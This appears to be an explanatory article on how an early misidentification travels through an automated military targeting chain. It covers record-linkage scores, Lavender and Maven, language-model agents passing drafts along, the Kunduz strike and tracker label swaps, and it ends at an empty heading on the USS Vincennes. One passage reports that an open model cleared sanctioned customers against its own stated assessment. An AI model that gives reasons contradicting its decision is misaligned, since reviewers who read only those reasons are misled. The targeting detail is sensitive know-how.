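# How one early misidentification passes through an automated targeting chain

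## From a database record to a strike order

A targeting chain, which soldiers often call a kill chain, is the sequence of steps an armed force takes from collecting data about a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. For decades people did most of this work and carried the results from one step to the next, on paper or between separate computer systems. Software now does a growing share. Programs label objects in satellite and drone pictures, match records from different databases, rank targets and draft documents, and many of them use an earlier program's output as input. A mistake near the start about what a building is, or about who is carrying a phone, can therefore reach the crew that fires the weapon, even if everyone after that point does their job properly.

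Armed forces divide the chain in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting the goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing its effect. Blanchard and Bruun add that in practice the phases overlap and loop back. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature that the civilian casualty monitor Airwars published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, has six stages instead: sensor and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. It follows an invented attack in an invented war. Airwars and AI Now say the story is simplified, but that the technology in it is already in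 use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. The story illustrates how the steps connect, but it isn't evidence that any particular army connects them that way.

Dividing the chain more finely, into eight steps, makes it easier to see the hand-offs, the points where one step's output becomes the next step's input.

### The steps in order

The first step is to collect data from satellites, drones, radars, phone intercepts and older intelligence files into a store of records, each ideally with a source and a date. In 2024, Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

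Identification turns those records into claims, such as that a building is a weapons store or that a phone belongs to a particular man. In the Airwars story, software flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks come and go. A phone enters the area and sends a text. A program translates it, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The system then matches the phone's registration to a thirty-year-old man, Christo.

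During selection, the force narrows the people and objects it has identified to a list of those it means to attack, usually in order of priority. The invented army scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy, and its system classes anyone who scores 7 or above as a member. Christo scores 7. The analyst has three minutes to review the posts, contacts and camera sightings behind the score, and confirms it after skipping some of them.

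A person or program then drafts the target package, a file that describes the target, the reasons for striking it and the proposed means. The package includes the identification and data on available weapons and nearby civilians. According to CSIS, an algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

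At the approval stage, the commander or officer who authorises the strike decides largely from what the package contains. The decision then becomes orders for a crew or a launcher. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that software can take over the job of creating target assignment messages in the right format and sending them to the units. An order can give a crew the coordinates, weapon and time it needs without the evidence that led to them.

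After the strike, analysts or software compare before and after images to judge whether it had its intended effect. They add this assessment to the database as a new record. They can confirm that a building collapsed without checking whether it was the right building.

### Three kinds of software

Most of the software in this sequence consists of what the military calls decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend options but leave the formal decision to a human. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks a target without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun write that a false identification in an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, whereas in a decision-support system it does harm only if people act on it. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that this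 distinction is superficial in practice, because people under time pressure tend to accept a recommendation without corroborating it, making the human decision a rubber stamp. The two positions are compatible, since a human can stop an error, but the chance of that depends on the time and material they have for checking.

"AI" in this setting covers programs that work in quite different ways, and they fail differently too.

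A detector takes in a video frame or a satellite picture and draws a box around part of it, with a label such as "truck" and usually a confidence score. On a Maven screen the box is yellow. Detectors are typically neural networks trained on many labelled examples, and they can make errors when the setting is unfamiliar or the lighting is poor. A detector has no access to the history of a place, so it may find a large building inside a walled compound but cannot determine who uses it this year.

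Data-fusion systems combine records from many sensors and files into a single picture, usually a map, on which each person, vehicle or site appears once with everything known about it attached. To build that picture, the system has to decide which records refer to the same thing. This saves analysts time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, recalled in an interview cited by CSIS that teams once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

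Language-model agents retrieve, summarise and draft. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and an agent is a language model that uses tools such as database search to carry out a task of several steps, then passes on its output. According to CSIS, Palantir, which builds Maven, says the system includes tools for analysing uploaded documents and setting up interactive assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US mapping agency, has said that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image software. In that use the model works from the labels. If the detector has labelled a bus as a missile launcher, the model receives a record of a missile launcher at a certain place and time, and unless somebody has also given it the picture, it has no evidence that the label is wrong.

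### When agents pass work to one another

Before Maven joined these functions, the path from identifying a target to acting on it ran through eight or nine separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that under the old arrangement "humans were literally moving detections left and right". This was slow, and retyping can introduce mistakes, but a person had each intermediate product on screen and might notice something odd. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list direct connection to existing systems, with no re-entry of information, as a defining function of the new software.

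Agents can also do the interpretive work that used to fall to the person in between. One might search the files on a site, a second summarise what the first found, and a third draft the case for a strike from that summary, without anyone having to open the original files. The human reader sees only the finished text, in which a ten-year-old database entry and that morning's drone footage may get one sentence each. Nobody checks that text against what the first agent retrieved unless the chain is designed to require it.

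Parts of this arrangement already exist. In a March 2026 post summarised by CSIS, Palantir showed detections from drone sensors flowing into Maven and then to an agent, which generated insights and recommended possible next steps. This was a vendor's demonstration, and it does not establish how units at war set up their own systems.

### Language models in US and Israeli targeting

US officials have publicly confirmed that language models run inside Maven. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move followed a dispute in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and on fully autonomous weapons. Michael added that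 Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. By then, more than 100,000 personnel used Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

Accounts of what the models did for particular strikes come from press reports. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and CSIS credits Maven with helping. Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Air Force Times reported that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for each strike. If so, a language model wrote part of the material that approvers relied on. Officials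 have described the division of labour more generally. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI tools reduce hours or days of work to seconds.

Announcements of AI targeting tools have outpaced the evidence of their use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". It does not say whether a person reviews what one agent passes to another, and it describes most of the benefits in the future tense. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target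 options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the project acknowledged that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

The record on Israel is thinner and comes mostly from journalists. Ben Kimon (2026) notes in the Hebrew article *The Technology at the Centre of the NAZA Storm* that foreign media investigations have exposed most of what the public knows. Much of that reporting concerns Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems that use AI to turn intelligence into targets. Blanchard and Bruun cite a March 2025 Guardian investigation into an Israeli military project to build a language model like ChatGPT from surveillance data on Palestinians. Khlaaf described an Associated Press finding that software had translated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload" and people had ended up on a target list as a result, though somebody caught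 the mistake. According to Kikar HaShabbat's Hebrew report *The Documents Revealed* (2026), the Israeli army says the technology is an aid and does not replace human judgement.

No armed force appears to have published a measurement of how errors spread through a targeting chain in use. The public figures concern speed and staffing. For example, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that took some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but this comparison does not measure how often the targets were right. Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60 percent but named no system or test. Even a sound figure for one component would not show what happens to its mistakes in later steps. Measurement would also need records that may not exist. A US military spokesperson told reporters that the force has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes,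 according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without such records, nobody can compare strikes that used AI with those that did not.

### The first error

A first error is a wrong identification, location or track link that a person or system makes early in the chain and that later steps rely on.

In an error of identity, the chain attaches the wrong name or description to a person, object or place. If Christo had lent his phone to a cousin who then sent the text, the registration would be accurate and the phone correctly matched to Christo, but the claim that he sent the text would be false. The mistranslation of "payment" is also an error of identity, because it changed how the system classified the speakers.

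A location error attaches a correct description to the wrong place. For example, a weapons store may exist, but the file lists the coordinates of the house next door.

Tracking errors affect moving targets. Software follows a vehicle by linking each new sighting to the earlier ones. Suppose a truck labeled "rocket crew" and a truck carrying vegetables pass under a bridge together. When they come out, the program may link the vegetable truck to the earlier sightings of the rocket crew, and the vegetable truck then carries that label from there on.

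Any of these errors can arise without software. A clerk can mistype an address, and a true entry can become false when a building changes hands and nobody updates the file. After the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the legal blog Opinio Juris, noted that AI had not necessarily created the faulty intelligence.

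A fresh mistake late in the chain can cause the same kind of harm as an early misidentification, but it needs a different remedy. Even when the package is right, somebody may swap two digits while writing the order, or the weapon's guidance may fail. A clerk can find swapped digits by comparing the order with the package, but that comparison won't reveal an early misidentification, because both documents contain the same error.

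In the other case, the identification is correct but the decision is bad. The man in the building is the commander the army was looking for, and the officer approves the strike although it will kill a great many neighbours. Israel had an argument of this kind in September 2026, when a film alleged that the army had approved strikes expecting hundreds of bystanders to die. Ben Kimon reports that the army firmly rejects the allegation. That dispute is about law and judgement, so a better database would not settle it.

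## Wrong identity: when records of different people or places are joined

An army may hold information about one man in a population register, a phone company's subscriber list, an old prison file and an informant's notes. These sources rarely share an identity number, so software has to work out which entries concern him. Computer scientists use the term entity resolution for deciding whether records refer to the same person, object or place. Places can be confused too, since two villages may share a name and one hospital may have three names. If the software joins the wrong records, it misidentifies the person or place, even when every record is accurate.

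### How software joins records

The software first puts the records into a common form. For instance, it converts dates to one format, and must determine whether "1/2/73" means 1 February or 2 January. Names are harder because customs differ on which parts a name has and their order. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) addressed this in Indian identity data by training a language model to split a name into its parts before training it to compare two names.

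Next the software narrows down the pairs. Two files with a million records each give a trillion possible pairs, so it compares only records that share something easy to look up, such as a district or the sound of a surname. This avoids most of the comparisons, but if the software selects pairs by district and the man has moved to a different one, it never compares his two records.

The software then scores each remaining pair and compares the score with a threshold. The method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969 uses two thresholds. The software joins pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one, and a clerk reviews those in between. Finally, the software merges the joined records into one file, which may be the only one available to later steps in the targeting chain.

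### What a match is worth

Fellegi and Sunter's score uses two probabilities, m and u, for each field, such as the name. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. Dividing m by u gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the agreement is if the records belong to the same person than if they don't.

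The score of a pair is a sum over the fields compared. A field that agrees adds log2(m/u), and a field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is usually negative. Each extra point doubles the odds of a match.

In this example with invented numbers, an analyst has a phone registration and searches for the owner in a register of a million people. Exactly one of them is the owner. One entry matches the registration on name, birth year and district.

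| Field that agrees | m | u | m/u | log2(m/u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.49 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 4.25 |
| District | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 3.00 |
| All three | 0.684 | 0.00005 | 13,680 | 13.74 |

All three fields are 13,680 times more likely to agree if the entry belongs to the owner than if it belongs to someone else. But the register contains 999,999 other people, and at a chance rate of 0.00005, about 50 of them will also match on all three. The probability that this entry is the right one is therefore 13,680 / (13,680 + 999,999), or about 1.35 percent.

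In a smaller register of 10,000 people, the same agreement would give a probability of about 58 percent. Each doubling of the register cancels one point of the score, so in the register of a million, a pair needs nearly 20 points to reach even odds. A threshold that worked for one town's files can therefore be much too low once a data-fusion system has added the rest of the country.

Adding up the points also assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that among records of different people, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. This assumption fails for families, because relatives share a surname and often live in the same district, and cousins may share a first name too. Suppose half the people with the owner's name live in his district, instead of the tenth assumed in the table. The ratio for the district drops from 8 to 1.6. About 250 other people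 then agree on all three fields, and the probability that the entry is the right one falls to about 0.27 percent. The software will still report 13.74 points unless somebody has built the family connection into the model.

Large databases cause the same problem in face searches. A post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, cites New York Times reporting that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, used recognition tools to pick faces out of crowds and grainy drone footage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clearview AI, a company that has offered its face-search system to Ukraine, claims to hold 10 billion images. The paper adds that the system's reliability remains unclear. If such a system wrongly accepted one image in a hundred million, a search through 10 billion would return about a hundred wrong images.

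### How often software gets it wrong

The best public measurements come from finance, where banks must check their customers against lists of sanctioned people. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) released 755,540 pairs of records from a database that combines 293 sources. One pair describes two men called Khalid Mehmood, both on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers, national identity numbers and addresses, one in Lahore and the other in Attock. The rule-based program that OpenSanctions used in production gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

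Over the whole test, that program found more than 99 percent of the true matches but also accepted about 60 percent of the pairs that belonged to different people or organisations. The test was hard because the software had already removed the easy non-matches when it narrowed down the candidates. OpenSanctions also deliberately sets its threshold low because its analysts review the results. Language models did much better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accepted about 4 percent of the false pairs and missed about 1 percent of the true ones.

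These figures can't be assumed to hold for targeting. Only 0.1 percent of the entities in the collection have a main name in Arabic script, and Smith and colleagues found that the language models' errors had two main causes. One was differences between scripts, and the other was small discrepancies, such as a date one day off, which led the models to classify records of the same person as two different people.

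The wording of the task also matters. In their standard instructions, the researchers told the models not to treat missing data as evidence of a difference, and to answer "same" unless they found a contradiction. The typical record in the collection has only five fields filled in, so it contains little that could contradict a match. Answering "same" by default is reasonable for a sanctions screen, where a false match usually takes up some of an analyst's time and a missed one may let a sanctioned person through, but in a targeting chain a false match can kill someone.

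### How a false merge spreads

Three invented records show how this can happen. Record A is a baker's entry in the population register. Record B is a phone subscription under the same name in the same district, with no birth year. Record C is an intelligence file on a militia member who used that phone number two years ago. The software joins A to B because the name and district match, and B to C because the phone number matches. A and C are now in one file, though they were never compared directly. A direct comparison would have shown that the two men were born eleven years apart. The merged file wrongly links the baker to the militia member's history and lists the baker's home address as the militia member's.

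The merged file also looks more complete than a correct file on either man, which would have gaps. It covers several years and has a photograph from the register, call records from the phone company and a rank from the intelligence file. An analyst, or a language model asked to summarise the file, could easily mistake this detail for evidence of a thorough investigation.

When an analyst at OpenSanctions joins two records of a person, the database also automatically joins the records' entries for the same political office. Automatic merges of this general kind account for 254,242 of the pairs in the collection, about a third, and analysts did not judge them individually. This saves a lot of work when the original judgement is right, but a single wrong judgement alters several records at once.

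The system loses more information if it stores one answer and discards the score and the runner-up. In the phone example, about 50 entries tie for first place. If the system records only one of them, a later reader sees a name beside a phone number and can't distinguish it from an identification based on a fingerprint. The error also becomes harder to correct. Suppose a report then places the named man in a hospital abroad while the phone was in use. An analyst who had the other candidates on file could cross him off and look at the rest, but if the file lists nobody else, the analyst may well doubt the hospital report instead. If the merge also overwrote the original records, separating two men's histories may be impossible.

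Keeping the score helps a later reader only if somebody has checked how often pairs with that score turn out to be right. Seeing 0.98 beside the name Khalid Mehmood would have given anyone more confidence in a false match.

### Arabic names in other spellings

Arabic and Persian names are often stored in databases in Latin letters, and different clerks spell them differently. Separate names can also end up with the same spelling, as when the Arabic names Sālim and Salīm both become "Salim" in a file that doesn't mark vowel length. Software that treats Mohammed, Muhammad and Mohamed as one name will find more true matches, but more names will also agree between records of different people. If this raises u for the name from 0.01 to 0.02, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 45, and a system that still uses 90 is using twice the correct ratio for every such match.

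Spelling can also hide the right record. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 12,200 artificial bank customers. Some represented people on the British and European sanctions lists but had their names in Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Fuzzy matching, which looks for similar strings of letters, found every customer whose name was exactly as listed but only 69 percent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A second method, which uses a neural network to compare names, raised this to 74 percent. A bank that misses a match may let a sanctioned customer through. An analyst looking for the owner of a phone may choose the wrong person, because if the owner's entry never becomes a candidate, every remaining candidate is someone else.

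Huyut then had three open language models decide which alerts to pass to an investigator. They failed to pass on about 2 percent of the listed people. Of the innocent customers who had triggered an alert, they passed on between 0.4 and 12.5 percent, depending on the model, while a simple rule based on birth dates passed on 18 percent. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, missed 24 listed people. In 17 of those cases, its decision contradicted its own assessment. It had usually judged the name to be a spelling variant and the date to be compatible, but then cleared the customer. A reviewer who read only the model's reasons would have found them correct, even though the decision was wrong.

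A change of script can affect a model's judgement even when the people and the question stay the same. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave models two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asked whether they belonged to the same person. With questions in Marathi, the small Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1 percent of the true pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5 percent in Devanagari, Marathi's usual script. Qwen hardly ever joined different people, but Google's even smaller Gemma-2-2b accepted about three-quarters of the false pairs in Devanagari.

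Much of Qwen's trouble came from the cutoff it used to separate true pairs from false ones. Adding a constant to its score for each pair raised the average of its accuracies on true and false pairs from 52.5 to 87.9 percent. Its scores therefore contained much of the relevant information even when its answers were wrong.

Both are small models from 2024, and the much larger ones now in use will probably do better. It is hard to say how much better they will do on names from Gaza or Iran. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on Persian names, and Huyut's test on Turkish spellings seems to be the closest to one on Arabic names.

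### A mistranslation in Israeli intelligence

The Associated Press reported the mistranslation of "payment" in a February 2025 investigation, for which it interviewed six current and former Israeli soldiers, three of them reserve intelligence officers. One officer said he had seen faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew lead to targeting mistakes. In Arabic, the word for "payment" is also the word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software translated it as the grip, and the person verifying the translation did not notice at first. The officer happened to be there and caught the error. Otherwise, he said, people who were talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

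In the interview about the Airwars feature, Khlaaf retells the AP's account using the word "payload" and describing people as already on a target list. The AP's text supports neither detail, and it doesn't identify the translation program as a language model.

The Israeli army told the AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. In this case someone checked the translation but nearly missed the error. A reviewer can't tell from a fluent Hebrew sentence that the Arabic word had two meanings, so they have to go back to the original. The AP reported that listening to the audio takes an extra step.

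The officer also described an Excel spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, that appeared in the system's profiles of several people. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students from one area of Gaza, and the system misidentified them as potential militants. The officer said that the files contained no other incriminating evidence and that he caught this mistake too. Both stories come from an anonymous source and concern errors that somebody caught, so we can't tell from them how many were missed.

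### Lavender

The most detailed allegations about false identification concern Lavender, an Israeli system for finding suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, by their account, it marked 37,000 people.

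The sources said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand. They found that Lavender had correctly identified 90 percent of them, and the army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the target was a man.

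In some of the mistakes the sources described, Lavender mistook one person for another. It flagged residents who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and others who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said most of the system's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. In other cases the system identified the person correctly but misclassified them. It flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative".

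The alleged 10 percent error rate therefore includes several kinds of error, not only those from entity resolution. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. But the actual rate may well have been different, because the figure came from one sample and the threshold changed. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army lowered the rating required for an attack, which made more people targets. The figure also depends on who counts as a member of Hamas, a boundary that one source called vague.

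The Israeli army rejects this account. In its full statement, in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the army says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

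The army's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained on video. The speaker, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold. He didn't name the software and, like the army, stressed that people make the decisions. Accounts of the checks differ partly because the army cites its directives, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces’ Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

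Even if the army's description is right, false matches remain a problem. A database that cross-references intelligence sources has to match records that concern the same man, and the army has given no figure for how often those matches are wrong.

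## Wrong place or wrong track: when the label belongs to something else

After software has joined the records on a target into one file, the targeting chain has to connect that file to a point on the ground or, if the target moves, to an object that sensors can follow. At this stage, the chain can attach a correct description to the wrong house or truck.

### Wrong coordinates and outdated descriptions

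Confusing two notations is a common cause of wrong coordinates. The latitude 32°15′30″, in minutes and seconds, looks much like 32°15.30′, in decimal minutes. The first means 15.5 minutes and the second 15.3, a difference of about 370 metres on the ground.

Software can also get coordinates wrong when it calculates them from drone video. A drone usually views its target at a slant, so the software works out where the camera's line of sight meets the ground, using the drone's position, the camera's exact direction and the height of the terrain. If the camera points 30 degrees below horizontal and the terrain model puts the ground 20 metres too low, the calculated point lies 20/tan 30°, or about 35 metres, beyond the true one. In a dense neighbourhood, that could be the next house or the one after it.

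In other cases the coordinate is right but the description is out of date. For example, a building listed as a barracks may since have become a clinic. The record on the school in Minab was reportedly outdated in this way. If 2 percent of the buildings in a town changed use every year, a ten-year-old description would have about an 18 percent chance of being wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and a list of 1,000 such descriptions would contain about 180 errors. These numbers are invented, and real rates would depend on the town and the war.

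A current satellite picture often exposes a wrong coordinate, for instance if the file describes a warehouse and the picture shows a field. It is less useful against an outdated description, because a former barracks may look just as it did when soldiers lived there. Finding that error requires recent information about who uses the building. The date on the file can also mislead, if it records when somebody last copied the entry rather than when somebody last checked it.

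### Why precise weapons correct neither error

Engineers measure a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the weapons land. The aim point is the coordinate in the order. A bomb with a circular error probable of 5 metres will therefore probably hit the house at that coordinate, regardless of who lives there.

Better guidance barely reduces the miss when the coordinate is wrong. If the errors are independent, the typical total miss is roughly the square root of the sum of the squared location and guidance errors. With a location error of 35 metres, halving the guidance error from 5 metres to 2.5 reduces the total miss only from 35.4 metres to 35.1. If the description of the target is outdated, the weapon may hit the wrong target even when it lands exactly on its aim point.

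A laser-guided weapon homes in on a spot that a soldier or an aircraft marks with a laser, so it depends on that soldier or the aircraft's crew choosing the right building. Precision protects the neighbours when the building is correctly identified, but it also makes the weapon more likely to hit the people inside a misidentified one.

### The hospital in Kunduz

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that fires its guns while circling a target, attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The intended target was a Taliban-held compound about 400 metres away, according to *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, US Central Command's public account of the military investigation.

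The crew's coordinates for that compound first led them to an open field. They then searched by eye for a building that fitted the target's description, and the hospital roughly matched it.

According to Air Force Times (2016), which drew on the investigation report, a sensor operator rechecked the location and told the rest of the crew that the coordinates now put his sensor on a different compound, an Afghan intelligence service facility. That was the right compound. The navigator answered "Copy" and asked for a description of the target, but kept watching the hospital and did not pass the information on. After talking with the troops on the ground, the crew turned the weapons back to the hospital.

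The crew had a coordinate that pointed to one compound and a description that seemed to fit another. The sensor operator's reading should have counted for more, because a coordinate identifies a single place while a general description fits many large buildings in a city. But the coordinates had already failed once that night, so the crew had a reason to distrust them.

MSF had given US officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and the military had entered them on its no-strike list of protected places. The crew could not readily access that list during the flight, and the hospital had no emblem they could readily see in the dark. The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began alerting US officials at about 2:19, but their messages had to pass through several levels of command, and the attack continued until about 2:38. Investigators counted at least 30 deaths, and MSF later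 raised its own count to 42. CENTCOM blames human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and says nobody in the crew or the ground force knew they were attacking a hospital.

### How software follows a moving object

A building doesn't move, so anyone who doubts the file can check the location again. The reliability of a vehicle's label depends on an unbroken series of sightings, which a program called a tracker builds. For each object, the tracker keeps a track consisting of an estimated position and speed and any label a person or program has attached.

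When a new picture or radar sweep arrives, the tracker predicts where each object should be. A truck travelling at 15 metres a second, for example, should be about 15 metres further along after one second. The tracker then compares the new observations with these predictions, discards any that are too far from every prediction, and matches the rest to existing objects' tracks. This matching is called track association.

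"Too far away" can't simply mean a fixed number of metres, because predictions are better in some directions than in others. A driver can easily speed up or brake, but will rarely leave the road. Trackers therefore use a statistical distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, which in its squared form is:

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the observed position and ẑ is the predicted one, so z − ẑ is the miss, split into a part along the road and a part across it. S, called a covariance matrix, is a table of how much such misses normally vary, given sensor noise and uncertainty in the prediction. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, works like dividing by the normal variation, so a miss counts for less in a direction where large misses are common. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number.

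Suppose observations of the truck typically miss its predicted position by 10 metres along the road and 3 metres across it, and the two errors are unrelated. An observation 15 metres further along the road than predicted has a squared distance of 15²/10², or 2.25. One 12 metres to the side has a squared distance of 12²/3², or 16. If the errors follow a bell curve, a limit of 9.21 admits 99 percent of the observations that come from the truck. With that limit, the tracker keeps the first observation and rejects the second, although the second is closer in metres.

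When vehicles are close together, one observation may fall within the limits of several tracks. Many trackers then pair observations with tracks so that the total distance between them is as small as possible.

### How a label moves to another vehicle

The pairing with the smallest total squared miss can be the wrong one. In the bridge example, the tracker predicts that the rocket crew will be 100 metres past the bridge and the vegetable truck 104 metres past it. But the rocket crew has sped up and reached 105 metres, while the vegetable truck has slowed and reached only 99. If both predictions are equally uncertain, the tracker can compare the squared misses directly. The correct pairing gives 5² + 5² = 50 and the swapped pairing gives 1² + 1² = 2. The tracker therefore chooses the swapped pairing and labels the vegetable truck as the rocket crew.

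In the next picture, the tracker predicts from the vegetable truck's position, and the vegetable truck appears near the predicted spot. The distances are small again and the track looks normal. The formula measures how well a new observation fits the track, so it can't detect that the track now follows a different truck.

Swaps are more likely when a vehicle passes behind cover. If the tracker's estimate of a truck's speed is typically off by 2 metres a second, the uncertainty about its position grows by about 2 metres for every second it is out of sight. After 30 seconds behind a row of buildings, that uncertainty is 60 metres, and the tracker has to consider about 180 metres of road in each direction to include 99 percent of true observations. With one vehicle every 30 metres, a dozen vehicles could be the truck.

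Many trackers also compare appearance, such as colour and shape. This helps a lot when a red lorry and a white van disappear behind a building together, but much less with two white saloon cars of the same model, especially if each covers only a few dozen pixels in a drone's video.

Even a small risk of a swap adds up over a long pursuit. If the chance is 5 percent at each of ten independent crossings, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Keeping the total at 5 percent would require a risk of about 0.5 percent per crossing. If the same two vehicles meet at all ten crossings, a second swap can undo the first, and the label ends up on the wrong vehicle about 33 percent of the time. In city traffic, the next crossing usually involves a different car, so a swapped label rarely returns to the right vehicle.

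More elaborate trackers keep several possible pairings open and use later observations to choose between them. This works well when the vehicles soon separate and one of them does something distinctive. But if the tracker passes only its best guess to the next step, an analyst sees one continuous line on a map and can't tell that the pairing made at the bridge was little better than a coin toss.

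Standard test scores can also hide the problem. One widely used measure, MOTA, adds up missed objects, false detections and identity swaps, divides the sum by the total number of object appearances across the video's frames, and subtracts the result from one. In a test with 10,000 appearances, a single swap lowers the score by a hundredth of a percentage point. But if that swap moves the "rocket crew" label to another truck, every later position in the track belongs to the wrong truck.

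### How accurate are Maven's detectors?

Trackers of this kind start from a detector's output. If the detector misses a truck in several pictures, uncertainty about the truck's position grows, just as it would if the truck were behind a building. If the detector labels a bus as a missile launcher, the tracker can follow the bus perfectly and still carry the wrong label.

The public figures on the accuracy of Maven's detectors are old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reported about 80 percent accuracy for the first version a week after its combat trials began. That version identified people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. Pentagon figures published in 2024 were lower. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the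 Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. Khlaaf's range has the same upper end.

The tests may have used different objects and pictures, so the drop from 80 to 60 percent doesn't show that the software got worse. A single percentage also leaves out how often a detector raises a false alarm. If ten of 1,000 vehicles are missile launchers, a detector that finds six of the ten and mistakes 2 percent of the other vehicles for launchers will report about 26 launchers, of which about 20 are something else.

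These figures are old by 2026 standards, and today's detectors are probably a good deal better, but no newer official accuracy figure seems to have appeared. Figures on speed are easier to find. CSIS, for example, calls the number of targets struck on the first day of the Iran war a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

### Two track numbers on the USS Vincennes

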